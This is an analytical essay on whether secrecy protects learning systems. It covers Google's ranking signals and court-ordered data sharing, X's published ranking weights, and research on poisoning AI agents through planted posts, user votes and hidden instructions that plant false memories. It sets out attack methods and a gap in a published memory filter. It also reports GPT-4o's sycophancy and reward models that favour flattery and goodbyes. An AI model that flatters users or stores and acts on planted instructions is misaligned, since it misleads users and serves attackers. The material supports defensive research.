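Suppose a search engine shows a link 1,000 times and people click it 300 times. The engine could use the ratio, 0.3, as a measure of usefulness and rank links with high ratios higher. Google had an early signal of this kind, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit that summarizes what Nayak told Google's expert witness. The signal was biased because people tend to click whatever comes first. For the query "currency conversion", a reasonable link in first place could get more clicks than an equally good one in second place, and those clicks would then keep it there. A Google engineer corrected the measure to allow for position.

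That problem arose without an attacker, but clicks are also easy to fake. Nayak gave this as one reason Google avoids ranking pages simply by how many clicks it expects them to get. Google still learns a great deal from clicks. A system called Navboost keeps a table of how often people clicked each page after each query, by location and type of device, over the last 13 months. Another, Glue, is built on a log of searches. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the log records the query, the user's language, location and device, everything on the results page, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long they stayed. Google trains RankEmbed, a machine-learning model, on 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. Google combines more than 100 basic signals, so clicks alone don't determine where a page ranks.

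### Fake tastes and planted posts

Recommendation systems often predict what someone will like from people with similar tastes. An attacker can exploit this with fake accounts. On a film site, for example, the fake accounts rate popular films much as everyone else does, so that they resemble many real users, and then give five stars to the film the attacker wants to promote. If twenty real users with similar tastes gave the film two stars on average and ten fake accounts give it five, the predicted rating rises from two to three.

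Researchers call this shilling. Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) was an early study of it, and most such attacks since then have tried to promote an item to all of a system's users. In the film example, the attacker needs to know only which films are popular and that the site matches people by taste, a fact such sites tend to advertise.

Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied an attack on AI agents that run people's social media accounts, reading the feed and liking posts. The attacker publishes a series of posts, and the agent's own likes bring more of them into its feed, so the attacker needs no fake ratings.

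They tested the attack on a simplified version of OASIS, a public simulator of social networks. It measures how similar a post is to the user's profile, and how similar it is to each of the last five posts the user liked. A post p then gets the score

s = sim(user, p) × (1 + w × average sim(p, liked posts)),

where w is normally 1. The feed takes the 100 posts with the highest scores and shows ten of them at random.

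The attacker writes posts in five stages. The first-stage posts closely match the user's profile, and each later stage matches it a little less but stays close to the stage before. If the 100 best ordinary posts range from 0.9 down to 0.8 in similarity to the profile, the attacker aims for about 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68 in the five stages. A final-stage post is normally too far from the user's interests to appear. The table shows, for one invented case, how this changes once the agent has liked five posts from the fourth stage.

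| | Similarity to profile | Similarity to liked posts | Score with no likes | Score after the likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| Final-stage post | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.33 |

Xing and colleagues ran the attack against 50 user profiles, using six language models as agents, with 2,000 ordinary posts, 200 planted posts and 400 rounds of browsing. Final-stage posts first filled half the feed after an average of about 180 to 250 rounds, depending on the model. Because of the agents' likes, 48 to 68 of the planted posts became candidates for a user's feed despite matching the profile too poorly to qualify otherwise. The agents liked 32 to 57 of these. An agent built with OpenClaw, software that people use to run their accounts, was also vulnerable.

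The attack was easier in the simulation than it would be on a real platform, because one post in eleven was planted and the feed ignored how new or popular posts were. The planted posts did nothing harmful, and the experiment measured only what the agents saw and liked.

Hiding the formula would probably not have helped much. The attacker needed to see the user's public profile, but didn't need to know how many posts the platform had or which model the agent used. Xing and colleagues tried skipping the first four stages, as an attacker who didn't understand the formula might. The final-stage posts still reached 40 of the 50 users, because some ordinary posts that the agents liked happened to resemble the final-stage posts.

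Changing the formula works better. If w is 0.2 in the invented case, the ordinary post scores 0.89 after the likes and the planted one 0.81. In the experiments, the later stages also took longer to appear when w was lower. An operator could publish a low w without weakening this protection, but the low w would also make the feed respond more slowly when a user took up a new interest.

### What the court ordered Google to share

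Much of what outsiders know about Navboost and Glue comes from an antitrust case that Google lost in 2024. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment, Google's exclusive deals to be the default search engine brought it far more queries than its rivals received. Google used those queries to improve its results, which attracted more users. Judge Amit Mehta therefore ordered Google to share some of the data it had gained.

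The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) granted the Justice Department and a group of states less than they had asked for in their case against Google. In its September opinion, the court considered each item of data about Google's index separately. According to FindLaw, Google must release some of these data once and the user data a limited number of times.

| Item | Kind of information | Must Google share it? |
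|---|---|---|
| Searches, clicks and hovers used to build Glue and RankEmbed | Raw data | Yes, with privacy safeguards |
| List of indexed pages, with the dates Google first saw and last visited them | Index records | Yes |
| Spam score of each page | Learned state, at least in part | Yes |
| Popularity and quality scores | Learned state | No |
| Glue and RankEmbed models | Learned state | No |

The last row is based on a summary by the marketing firm Momentic, according to which Google can keep the models and signals it builds from the user data. The spam score is harder to classify because the court couldn't tell from the evidence how much it depends on what users do.

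The court wanted rivals to have data that Google had because of its size, but not the results of its engineering. It compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid built from simpler signals. The plaintiffs' proposal would have forced Google to disclose a top-level signal if even one of the signals at the bottom came from user data. Quality scores come mostly from the pages themselves, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much the popularity score depended on user data. Google had also argued that disclosing these scores would let rivals reverse-engineer its ranking, but the court found that it didn't need to decide this.

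Only "qualified competitors" can receive the data. They must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to compete in the market. At Google's request, Mehta required them to requalify every year, reasoning that an audit comes too late once the data has been misused. Competitors also can't sell or pass on the data without permission. These rules are a form of tiered disclosure, though they give rivals more than they give the public, researchers or users.

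### Does fighting spam depend on obscurity?

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes the affidavit that Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, filed in support. Reid wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" because outside knowledge of a spam-fighting mechanism or signal "eliminates the value" of it. She thought spammers could realistically get the scores through a leak or a breach at a competitor.

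Reid gives the example of spammers, who often buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content with spam. With a list of Google's scores, they could choose sites that Google considers low-risk. The list would reveal learned state but not how Google calculates a score, so the example supports hiding the scores but not necessarily the learning rule.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026) answered in a brief that Google updates its spam scores continuously, so a single release of old scores gives spammers no permanent way around its filters. The brief adds that secrecy alone wouldn't make the scores a trade secret, because a trade secret must also give its owner an economic advantage.

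The point about snapshots is convincing for pages that Google already suspects, but less so for Reid's example. If a leaked list contained 10,000 small, respectable sites and a tenth of their scores got worse within a year, a spammer would still have 9,000 good targets. Spammers can already find trusted sites by seeing what ranks well on Google, but those sites are likely to be expensive or well protected. The list would be most useful for finding obscure sites with clean scores. How long a hijacked site stayed useful would depend on how soon Google noticed the new content, which the leak wouldn't delay.

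Disclosure would also help some defenders. The head of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that the company would immediately use the scores to decide which sites its crawlers should visit first. Google agreed to share comparable index data with Yahoo Japan in a 2010 contract, which suggests that it found a similar risk acceptable then. This doesn't prove that the new release is safe, because a single partner is easier to supervise than several competitors.

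Reid's general claim also goes further than the evidence from Google's engineers. PageRank, which rates a page by the links that lead to it, is widely known, and Google still uses it as a key quality signal. Nayak did describe how advertisers exploited a signal that counted links, by building large sites full of useless content to attract searchers and show them ads. Google responded by developing new signals. It has also told website owners some of what it rewards, announcing as mobile phones spread that it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches on phones. A site could benefit only by becoming easier to read on a phone, so the announcement didn't meet the conditions for harmful gaming.

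Another of Nayak's arguments is in tension with Reid's. To show how easily rivals could copy Google, he said that even a few hundred queries with their results would be enough to approximate some of its signals. Anyone, including a spammer, can collect results by typing in searches. This may not apply to spam scores, which Google doesn't display, but it suggests that secrecy hides less of the ranking than Reid implies.

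The raw user data could help attackers in a way Reid's example doesn't cover. For a rare query, the log might show that the leading page had received only a dozen clicks in 13 months. An attacker would then know that a few fake clicks could noticeably change the count, just as an attacker who knows the current vote can work out how many accounts to buy. The privacy safeguards may remove this risk, since a rare query can also identify the person who made it.

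Nobody has yet been able to observe the harm that Reid predicts. On May 7, Mehta refused to suspend the order, although Google may ask again. He reasoned that neither the court nor the parties had a "concrete point of reference" for the harms because sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The Justice Department and the states have also appealed, because they consider the remedies too weak. In October both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has complained to the trial court that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond the court's order.

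### X publishes its ranking code

In 2023, X published part of its ranking code, along with a list of the weights in use that April. A feed might use such weights by estimating the chance that a viewer will like a post and the chance that the viewer will copy its link, multiplying each chance by a weight, and adding the results. X left the weights out of the newer versions it released in January and May 2026, so those versions were of little use for an audit.

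| | Chance of a like | Chance of a copied link | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a copied link counts 40 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Post B | 5% | 0.5% | 0.055 | 0.25 |

The same code ranks A first with one set of weights and B first with the other. A researcher with only the code could tell that the feed considers both actions, but couldn't tell which posts it favors.

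The release of August 13, 2026 filled this gap. Antipov (2026) describes it in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* as much more informative than the earlier releases. It includes the weights in use, a bonus for new authors, penalties for negative reactions, and the filters that can quietly remove a post from recommendations. A copied link counts 40 times as much as a like. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X put the code under an open-source licence.

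People began adapting the day X published its algorithm. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that most people were still trying to get likes and that this was why nobody saw their posts. Two weeks later, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians on what the rules meant for videos, replies and links to other sites. Marketers had been guessing at these rules for years, so one effect of publication was to improve their guesses.

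Some of this adaptation is hard to classify as gaming. A musician who uploads a video to X instead of linking to it elsewhere does what the rule rewards without making better music. If X penalizes links to keep people on its site, the upload serves X's purpose, though perhaps not the audience's. Publishing the rule at least lets people see the penalty and object to it.

A ring of accounts that copy one another's links would be a clearer case. Copying a link takes a moment, and a copy made as a favor gives X no information about the post. Before August, such a ring might have wasted its effort on likes. How much it can gain now depends on how X's model learns to predict who will copy a link, whose behavior it learns from, and how well X excludes fake accounts. Those parts of the learning rule matter more here than the published weight of 40.

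The advice from Malk and Houghton shows that people changed their behavior, but it isn't evidence that manipulation increased. X could look for an increase by comparing how often suspicious accounts copied links before and after August 13. Outsiders might instead watch black-market prices for fake engagement. If sellers started charging much more for copied links than for likes, they would evidently have read the weights, and their customers would expect buying copied links to work.

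X's owner, Elon Musk, also promised that outside auditors would check whether the live system runs the published code. Without such a check, a company could publish one set of weights and use another. According to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), a Chinese news report, X hadn't named any auditors by late July or said how it would keep the code up to date. Security researchers worried, according to the same report, that attackers could study the published code for flaws X hadn't yet fixed. Musk had said X would first search the code for vulnerabilities. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that earlier promises of openness had fallen short.

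### Can X's experience test Google's claim?

X's releases of January and May 2026 contained too little information to test whether openness ruins a platform's defences. The weights and filters published in August make a test possible, but its result would apply only partly to Google. X has published much of its rule publicly, while the court ordered Google to give data and scores to a few competitors and let it keep its methods secret. If manipulation of X doesn't increase, that will be evidence against Reid's general claim about spam-fighting mechanisms, but it won't show whether a leaked list of low-risk websites would help spammers.

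X does reveal one kind of learned state. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the August update lets users check whether X may have restricted their posts. This helps people who have lost their audience without knowing why. But a spammer can also post, check, adjust the post and try again, which is why Gmail refused to sort its users' spam folders by score. The risk depends on how detailed and how prompt the answers are. A spammer looking for a respectable site to hijack could use Google's scores to choose one, but would learn nothing from a tool that covers only the spammer's own posts.

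## Does secrecy protect the feedback and memory of AI assistants?

AI assistants learn from votes on their answers and from text they read while they work, and an attacker can supply both. Researchers have used both routes to corrupt what assistants learn, without seeing any provider's confidential rules. But they couldn't test all of the providers' secret filters, so secrecy may still help in ways their experiments didn't show.

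### Voting for a false answer

An ordinary user can vote on an assistant's answers but can't write them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this limit by asking a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one. After they retrained the model on these votes, it favored the false statement even when nobody asked it to choose at random.

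The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset. The attacker promoted claims about things that don't exist, false financial news, and code that doesn't check whether a website is genuine. The table shows how often the retrained model gave the attacker's answer.

| What the attacker promoted | Choice of two answers | Open question |
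|---|---|---|
| Things that don't exist | 65%, up from 5% | The model gave its old answer |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | The model gave its old answer |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

People mostly ask assistants open questions, so the last column is the better guide to real harm. On the two factual subjects, the model kept its old answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 pieces of feedback. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Votes were much better at encouraging things the model already knew how to do, such as writing careless code.

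The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when offered two answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest votes pushed the model in unrelated directions and so did little to counter the hostile ones.

The experiment was realistic in what it let the attacker do, but not in its scale or safeguards. A popular assistant might collect a million votes between updates, so 100 false ones would be 0.01% of the total, compared with 1% in the test. The experiment also had no cap on votes and no filter for suspicious ones, and the researchers couldn't evaluate the safeguards in commercial products. But a general check before release might not have caught the poisoning, because the poisoned models did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge. With another common training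 method, DPO, the false answers appeared in only 5% of replies to open questions.

The attacker used one important fact about the learning rule, that the provider trains on votes, and OpenAI has published this about ChatGPT. The useful secret would be how a provider filters those votes. For example, a provider might ignore votes on any answer whose content the user dictated. That filter could work even if attackers knew about it, because a model is unlikely to describe a particular nonexistent animal unless someone describes it first. The filter would be less effective against votes for insecure code, which models sometimes write without being told to.

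### From a document to a false memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents that someone might ask an assistant about, such as news articles, legal filings and computer code. The instructions were meant to make the assistant store something false about the user. For instance, a shopping page might make the assistant record that the user prefers a certain brand, which would then influence the assistant's advice weeks later.

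They tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was a working instruction for an agent, such as copying finished files to an outside address. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant wrote the memory, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it. The table gives the range of results across models when the later conversation was on a related subject.

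| Step | False tastes, beliefs and details | False working instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the assistant itself | 64% to 99.8% | 6.5% to 97% |
| Written by a separate memory program | 14% to 86% | 5.5% to 83% |
| Retrieved later | 90% to 95% | 94% to 98% |
| Acted on, once retrieved | 42% to 85% | 60% to 89% |
| All steps together | 41% to 74% | 3% to 66% |

For the retrieval and action rows, the researchers inserted the memories themselves so they could also study models that had refused to write them. The last row shows results for attacks run from start to finish on five of the models. When the later conversation was on an unrelated subject, at most 1% of the false tastes and 5% of the false instructions had any effect.

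Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to fool. It stored only 6.5% of the false working instructions, and often told the user that the document contained a false instruction. Most other models that resisted an attack ignored it without telling the user.

Pulipaka and colleagues developed the wording of the attack by automated trial and error on a smaller model, then used two other Claude models to pick the best version. They did this without using the target assistants' rules, which they needed only to build a realistic test. For that test, they reconstructed the memory instructions for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly from copies that had leaked online. Much of what the companies had kept secret was therefore already public.

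The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because these attacks had already worked in the reconstructed versions, the figures don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. But the products' undisclosed filters missed nearly all of these attacks.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, ran a similar attack on assistants that manage email and calendars. The attacker knew nothing specific about the memory system but could use an old public collection of business emails to predict what people would ask for. The assistants stored about 98% of the false memories, which took effect about 60% of the time.

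### Do real memories crowd out false ones?

Most assistants in use already hold memories, which may reduce the effect of a false one. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. All the staff share one memory of past questions and answers. An attacker with an ordinary account tried to make the assistant return one patient's data when somebody asked about another patient.

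| Memory before the attack | Memories retrieved per question | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six real memories | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six real memories | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six real memories were correct answers about the same patient. They resembled the new question more closely than the poisoned memories did, so they tended to be among the three memories the assistant retrieved. Doubling the attacker's messages from two to four made no significant difference. But when the assistant retrieved ten memories instead of three, it had room for all six real ones and all four poisoned ones.

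The test covered only one pair of patients, and other experiments found less protection. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, existing memories usually had little effect on whether an assistant wrote a false one. Torres and colleagues attacked email assistants that already held memories from a simulated working week. Real memories seem to help mainly when they concern the same subject as the false one. An assistant that remembers a user's meetings and deadlines may have no memory that contradicts a false claim about a supplier.

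The attacker in the hospital knew that staff shared a memory and that similar questions would bring it up. A user could infer both. It was harder to find out how many memories the system retrieved and what the memory already said about each patient. Knowing what the memory said would be more useful to an attacker, who could then look for patients with no history. As with spam filters, hiding what the system has learned would probably protect the hospital more than hiding the rule by which it learns.

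### Companies that plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant memories too. Some websites have a button for summarizing the page with an AI assistant. On the sites Microsoft identified, the button opened the assistant with a prefilled message asking it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons had made the technique easy to copy, and their makers advertised them as a way to get a website into AI assistants' memories.

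These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't report how many assistants stored a recommendation. A review of email would also miss links that appeared only on websites.

The companies relied on two visible features. A link can fill in a message, and assistants store things on request. A provider can hardly hide either, since people have to know they can ask an assistant to remember something. The provider could instead treat filled-in text as untrusted, or ask the user before storing anything from it. Both defences would work just as well if the companies knew about them.

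### Filters at the memory write

The simplest defence against poisoned documents is to tell the assistant not to store something just because a document contains an instruction to do so. A plain warning had little effect on GPT-5.4, which still stored 97% of the false tastes and beliefs in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. They then used an automated process to develop a longer instruction, which lets the assistant store something only if the user has typed a request for it. Another defence put markers around the document to show that it was untrusted and added a reminder after it.

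They tested each defence against the original attack and against an adapted version, developed by practising on a model with a defence switched on. The table shows how often each model stored a false preference, belief or personal detail.

| Model | Longer instruction, original attack | Longer instruction, adapted attack | Markers, original attack | Markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
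| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.6% | 70% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.2% | 65% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% | 25% | 79% | 67% |

Adapting the attack made it much more effective against the longer instruction on some models, but didn't help at all on Claude or Gemini. Against the markers, adapting the attack sometimes made it less effective. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the attacker's preparation.

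With the longer instruction, the models still almost always carried out direct requests to remember something. But the instruction doesn't suit an assistant that chooses what to store, as ChatGPT's newer memory does. It also treats whatever is in the message box as the user's own writing, even when a website's button filled it in. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds more generally that assistants that write and retrieve memories freely do better on long tasks but give attackers more openings.

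Torres and colleagues designed a more flexible filter and published all of its thresholds. In the middle of its three versions, a language model scores each possible memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), reliability (r), how identifiable its source is (o) and how risky its type is (t). The filter then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and stores the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. Instructions have a t of 1, and email from untrusted senders has an o of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore gets a V of 0.8, and the filter rejects it.

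Anyone who reads the formula can also find a gap in it. Contact details have a t of only 0.1, so an untrusted email claiming that a colleague has a new address gets a V of 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential, U is at least 0.6 even when the claim is completely unreliable, and the filter stores it. An attacker could exploit this gap, but a reviewer could also report it, as Anderson's argument about openness implies. The strictest version of the filter already addresses this gap by rejecting memories that seem likely to redirect someone's messages. Torres and colleagues report that their defences greatly reduced successful attacks and kept the assistants useful.

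If a language model applies a filter, its decisions can be hard to predict even for someone who has read its rules. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that scored how much the assistant should trust each possible memory. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 memories it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score, although 54 of the 82 came from the attacker.

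Partial defences may still be worthwhile. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of their answers without a defence, and 27% when one method cleaned their memories. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success using a separate model to scan documents before the assistant read them. The best scanner caught at least 99.9% of poisoned documents and raised no false alarms. However, it ran on a freely downloadable model, so an attacker could practise on a copy, and the test used only 20 fixed kinds of attack.

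### Did secrecy help?

None of these attacks relied on secret knowledge of the learning rule. The table lists what each attacker used and what might have remained hidden.

| Attack | Facts about the rule it used | How an outsider could learn them | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | The provider trains on votes | Published | How the provider filters votes |
| Documents and emails | The assistant stores facts from its work | Published, and visible in use | Filters around the live product |
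| Patient records | Staff share a memory, and similar questions retrieve it | Inferable from use | What the memory already holds |
| Summary buttons | The assistant stores what users ask it to | Published, and visible in use | How the provider filters links |

One interpretation is that secrecy gave little protection because attackers needed only the ordinary interface. The evidence from memory supports this well. Pulipaka and colleagues used other models to develop their attack, the instructions they reconstructed had already leaked, and live products stored most of the false memories they tried to plant.

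The filters that worked may have been the undisclosed ones. Researchers may never write about an attack that a hidden filter stopped, and Hillel and colleagues tested no commercial filters. Microsoft says that several previously reported attacks on its assistant no longer work. It publishes some search terms that customers can use to find suspicious links, but describes its own filters only in general language. Those filters may depend on that secrecy, or they may be good enough to work without it.

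Claude's results suggest a strong defence needn't be secret. Claude resisted most of the false working instructions in a reconstruction that used its leaked instructions and no outside filters. It still did comparatively well when the researchers gave it setups modelled on other assistants, so they suspect its safety training was responsible. That defence is hard to read from the model's weights, but an attacker with an account can test it.

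Secrecy therefore probably adds little protection for memory. The evidence doesn't settle whether it protects votes, though a vote filter could stay secret for longer because attackers see the effect of their votes only after retraining.

A provider could test whether secrecy protects feedback and memory by inviting outside teams to attack a private copy of its product with all its real filters on. It would randomly assign the teams to four groups.

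| | No practice before the test | Practice allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Filters kept secret | Group A | Group B |
| Filters fully described | Group C | Group D |

The comparison between B and D matters most, because real attackers can practise. If both groups succeed about equally often, secrecy adds little. If B succeeds in 20% of its attacks and D in 60%, the filters depend heavily on secrecy. The provider should also count attempts, since secrecy might only slow attackers down. The adapted attacks in *Hidden in Memory* don't show how much secrecy contributes, because the researchers who developed them both knew the defence and practised against it.

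To test votes, the provider would retrain private copies of the model on real feedback mixed with the teams' votes. To practice, the teams would need to see the results of several rounds of retraining, which makes the experiment expensive. Microsoft could run a cheaper check on its own data by looking at whether companies have removed its search terms from their links since it published them in February 2026.

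## What goes wrong with a learning rule when nobody attacks it?

A learning rule can go wrong even when every vote is honest. People sometimes reward answers that are bad for them, and training can produce a model that scores well without doing the task. No attacker causes these faults, so keeping the rule secret can't prevent them. Secrecy can only affect how easily people notice a fault and work out its cause.

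### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During training, GPT-4o writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

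For example, suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the operator multiplies the chance of a thumbs-up by a weight and adds the result to the main score, the flattering reply gets the higher total when the weight exceeds 0.5, even though the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal.

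OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because none of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial's measures included thumbs-up votes, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by the signal it had just trained the model to raise. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against its good test results and released the update.

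Over the weekend, OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up and said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

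OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail about what was different.

### Would openness have helped?

Anyone chatting with the model could notice the flattery, but could not tell what caused it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users explain flattery. Some blame training on human ratings, others suspect a business decision to keep people engaged, and a few blame the users themselves. The first explanation was close to correct for the April update, but users could not confirm it until OpenAI did.

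Publishing the rule probably wouldn't have prevented the release, since OpenAI knew the whole rule and its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. But if OpenAI had announced that it was about to use votes as a reward, outside researchers could have tested for flattery on the first day. The announcement would have been even more useful if the change had been slow. An assistant that became slightly more agreeable each month might never provoke a wave of complaints, so people would need another reason to test for flattery.

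Openness also helps researchers find out where flattery comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases flattery when flattering answers are more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. If 20% of all its answers flatter the user but 30% of its best-scoring answers do, training raises the share of flattering answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that flattery arises mainly before preference training, when the model learns from ordinary text and from example answers that developers selected. Both findings can be right, because preference training may amplify a habit the model already has.

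*Don't Blame The Preferences* could trace flattery through every saved stage because it used models whose developers had published the entire training process. Outsiders can't do the same for GPT-4o. The finding also may not apply to the April update. Preference training normally uses pairs of answers that annotators have compared, but OpenAI had added votes from users. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt any company that blames flattery entirely on its users' tastes.

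### What honest reactions reward

Two papers from Meta describe in more detail how honest reactions can mislead a rule. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more "love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's assistant. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which replies would get one, combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant on at least a million prompts each.

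| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who hadn't finished chatting. In a million replies, it would get about 280 extra hearts and say "bye" in about 20,800 extra replies, or about 74 for each extra heart. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

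According to the paper's introduction, the models stayed helpful and safe while gaining up to 28% more hearts. But the helpfulness score of the version that gained 28% fell by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to an assistant that refuses a request, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

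Hearts do carry useful information. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often people gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts. A measure that works well for comparing models can stop working once a model is trained to raise it.

Meta's second paper reaches a firmer conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They give four reasons not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward:

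- People often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favors long answers over questions.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of good to bad reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict the reaction by recognizing the use, without judging the answer.
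- Reward models give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

All four problems come from normal use of the feedback button, so a vote cap or a filter for fake accounts wouldn't remove them. Nie and colleagues therefore rely mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. They use predicted reactions only to help choose the best of several answers as a training example.

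Even annotators' judgments can make a model worse if it is trained too heavily on them. When Meta tested version 12, its reward model rated the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In a live test, people who used the characters engaged with them 2.9% less. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. Publishing that limit wouldn't help anyone with fake accounts. However, Meta measures success by engagement, so these tests wouldn't catch a version that people used more than was good for them.

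In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating emojis in the earlier messages of its practice conversations. To predict this fault, an outsider would probably have needed to see those conversations as well as the scoring formula.

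The reward model also went out of date quickly. A version trained on annotators' comparisons up to late September 2024 did no better than chance on comparisons collected from live chats a month later. If Meta had published the model only once, outsiders would soon have had a poor guide to what Meta was rewarding.

People also praise assistants for doing things they shouldn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, apparently because users liked that the model didn't refuse. In one collection, some people praised the model to encourage it to do harmful tasks. They presumably just wanted the answer, but a rule that counted praise as evidence of quality would make such answers more likely for everybody.

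### Loopholes that training finds

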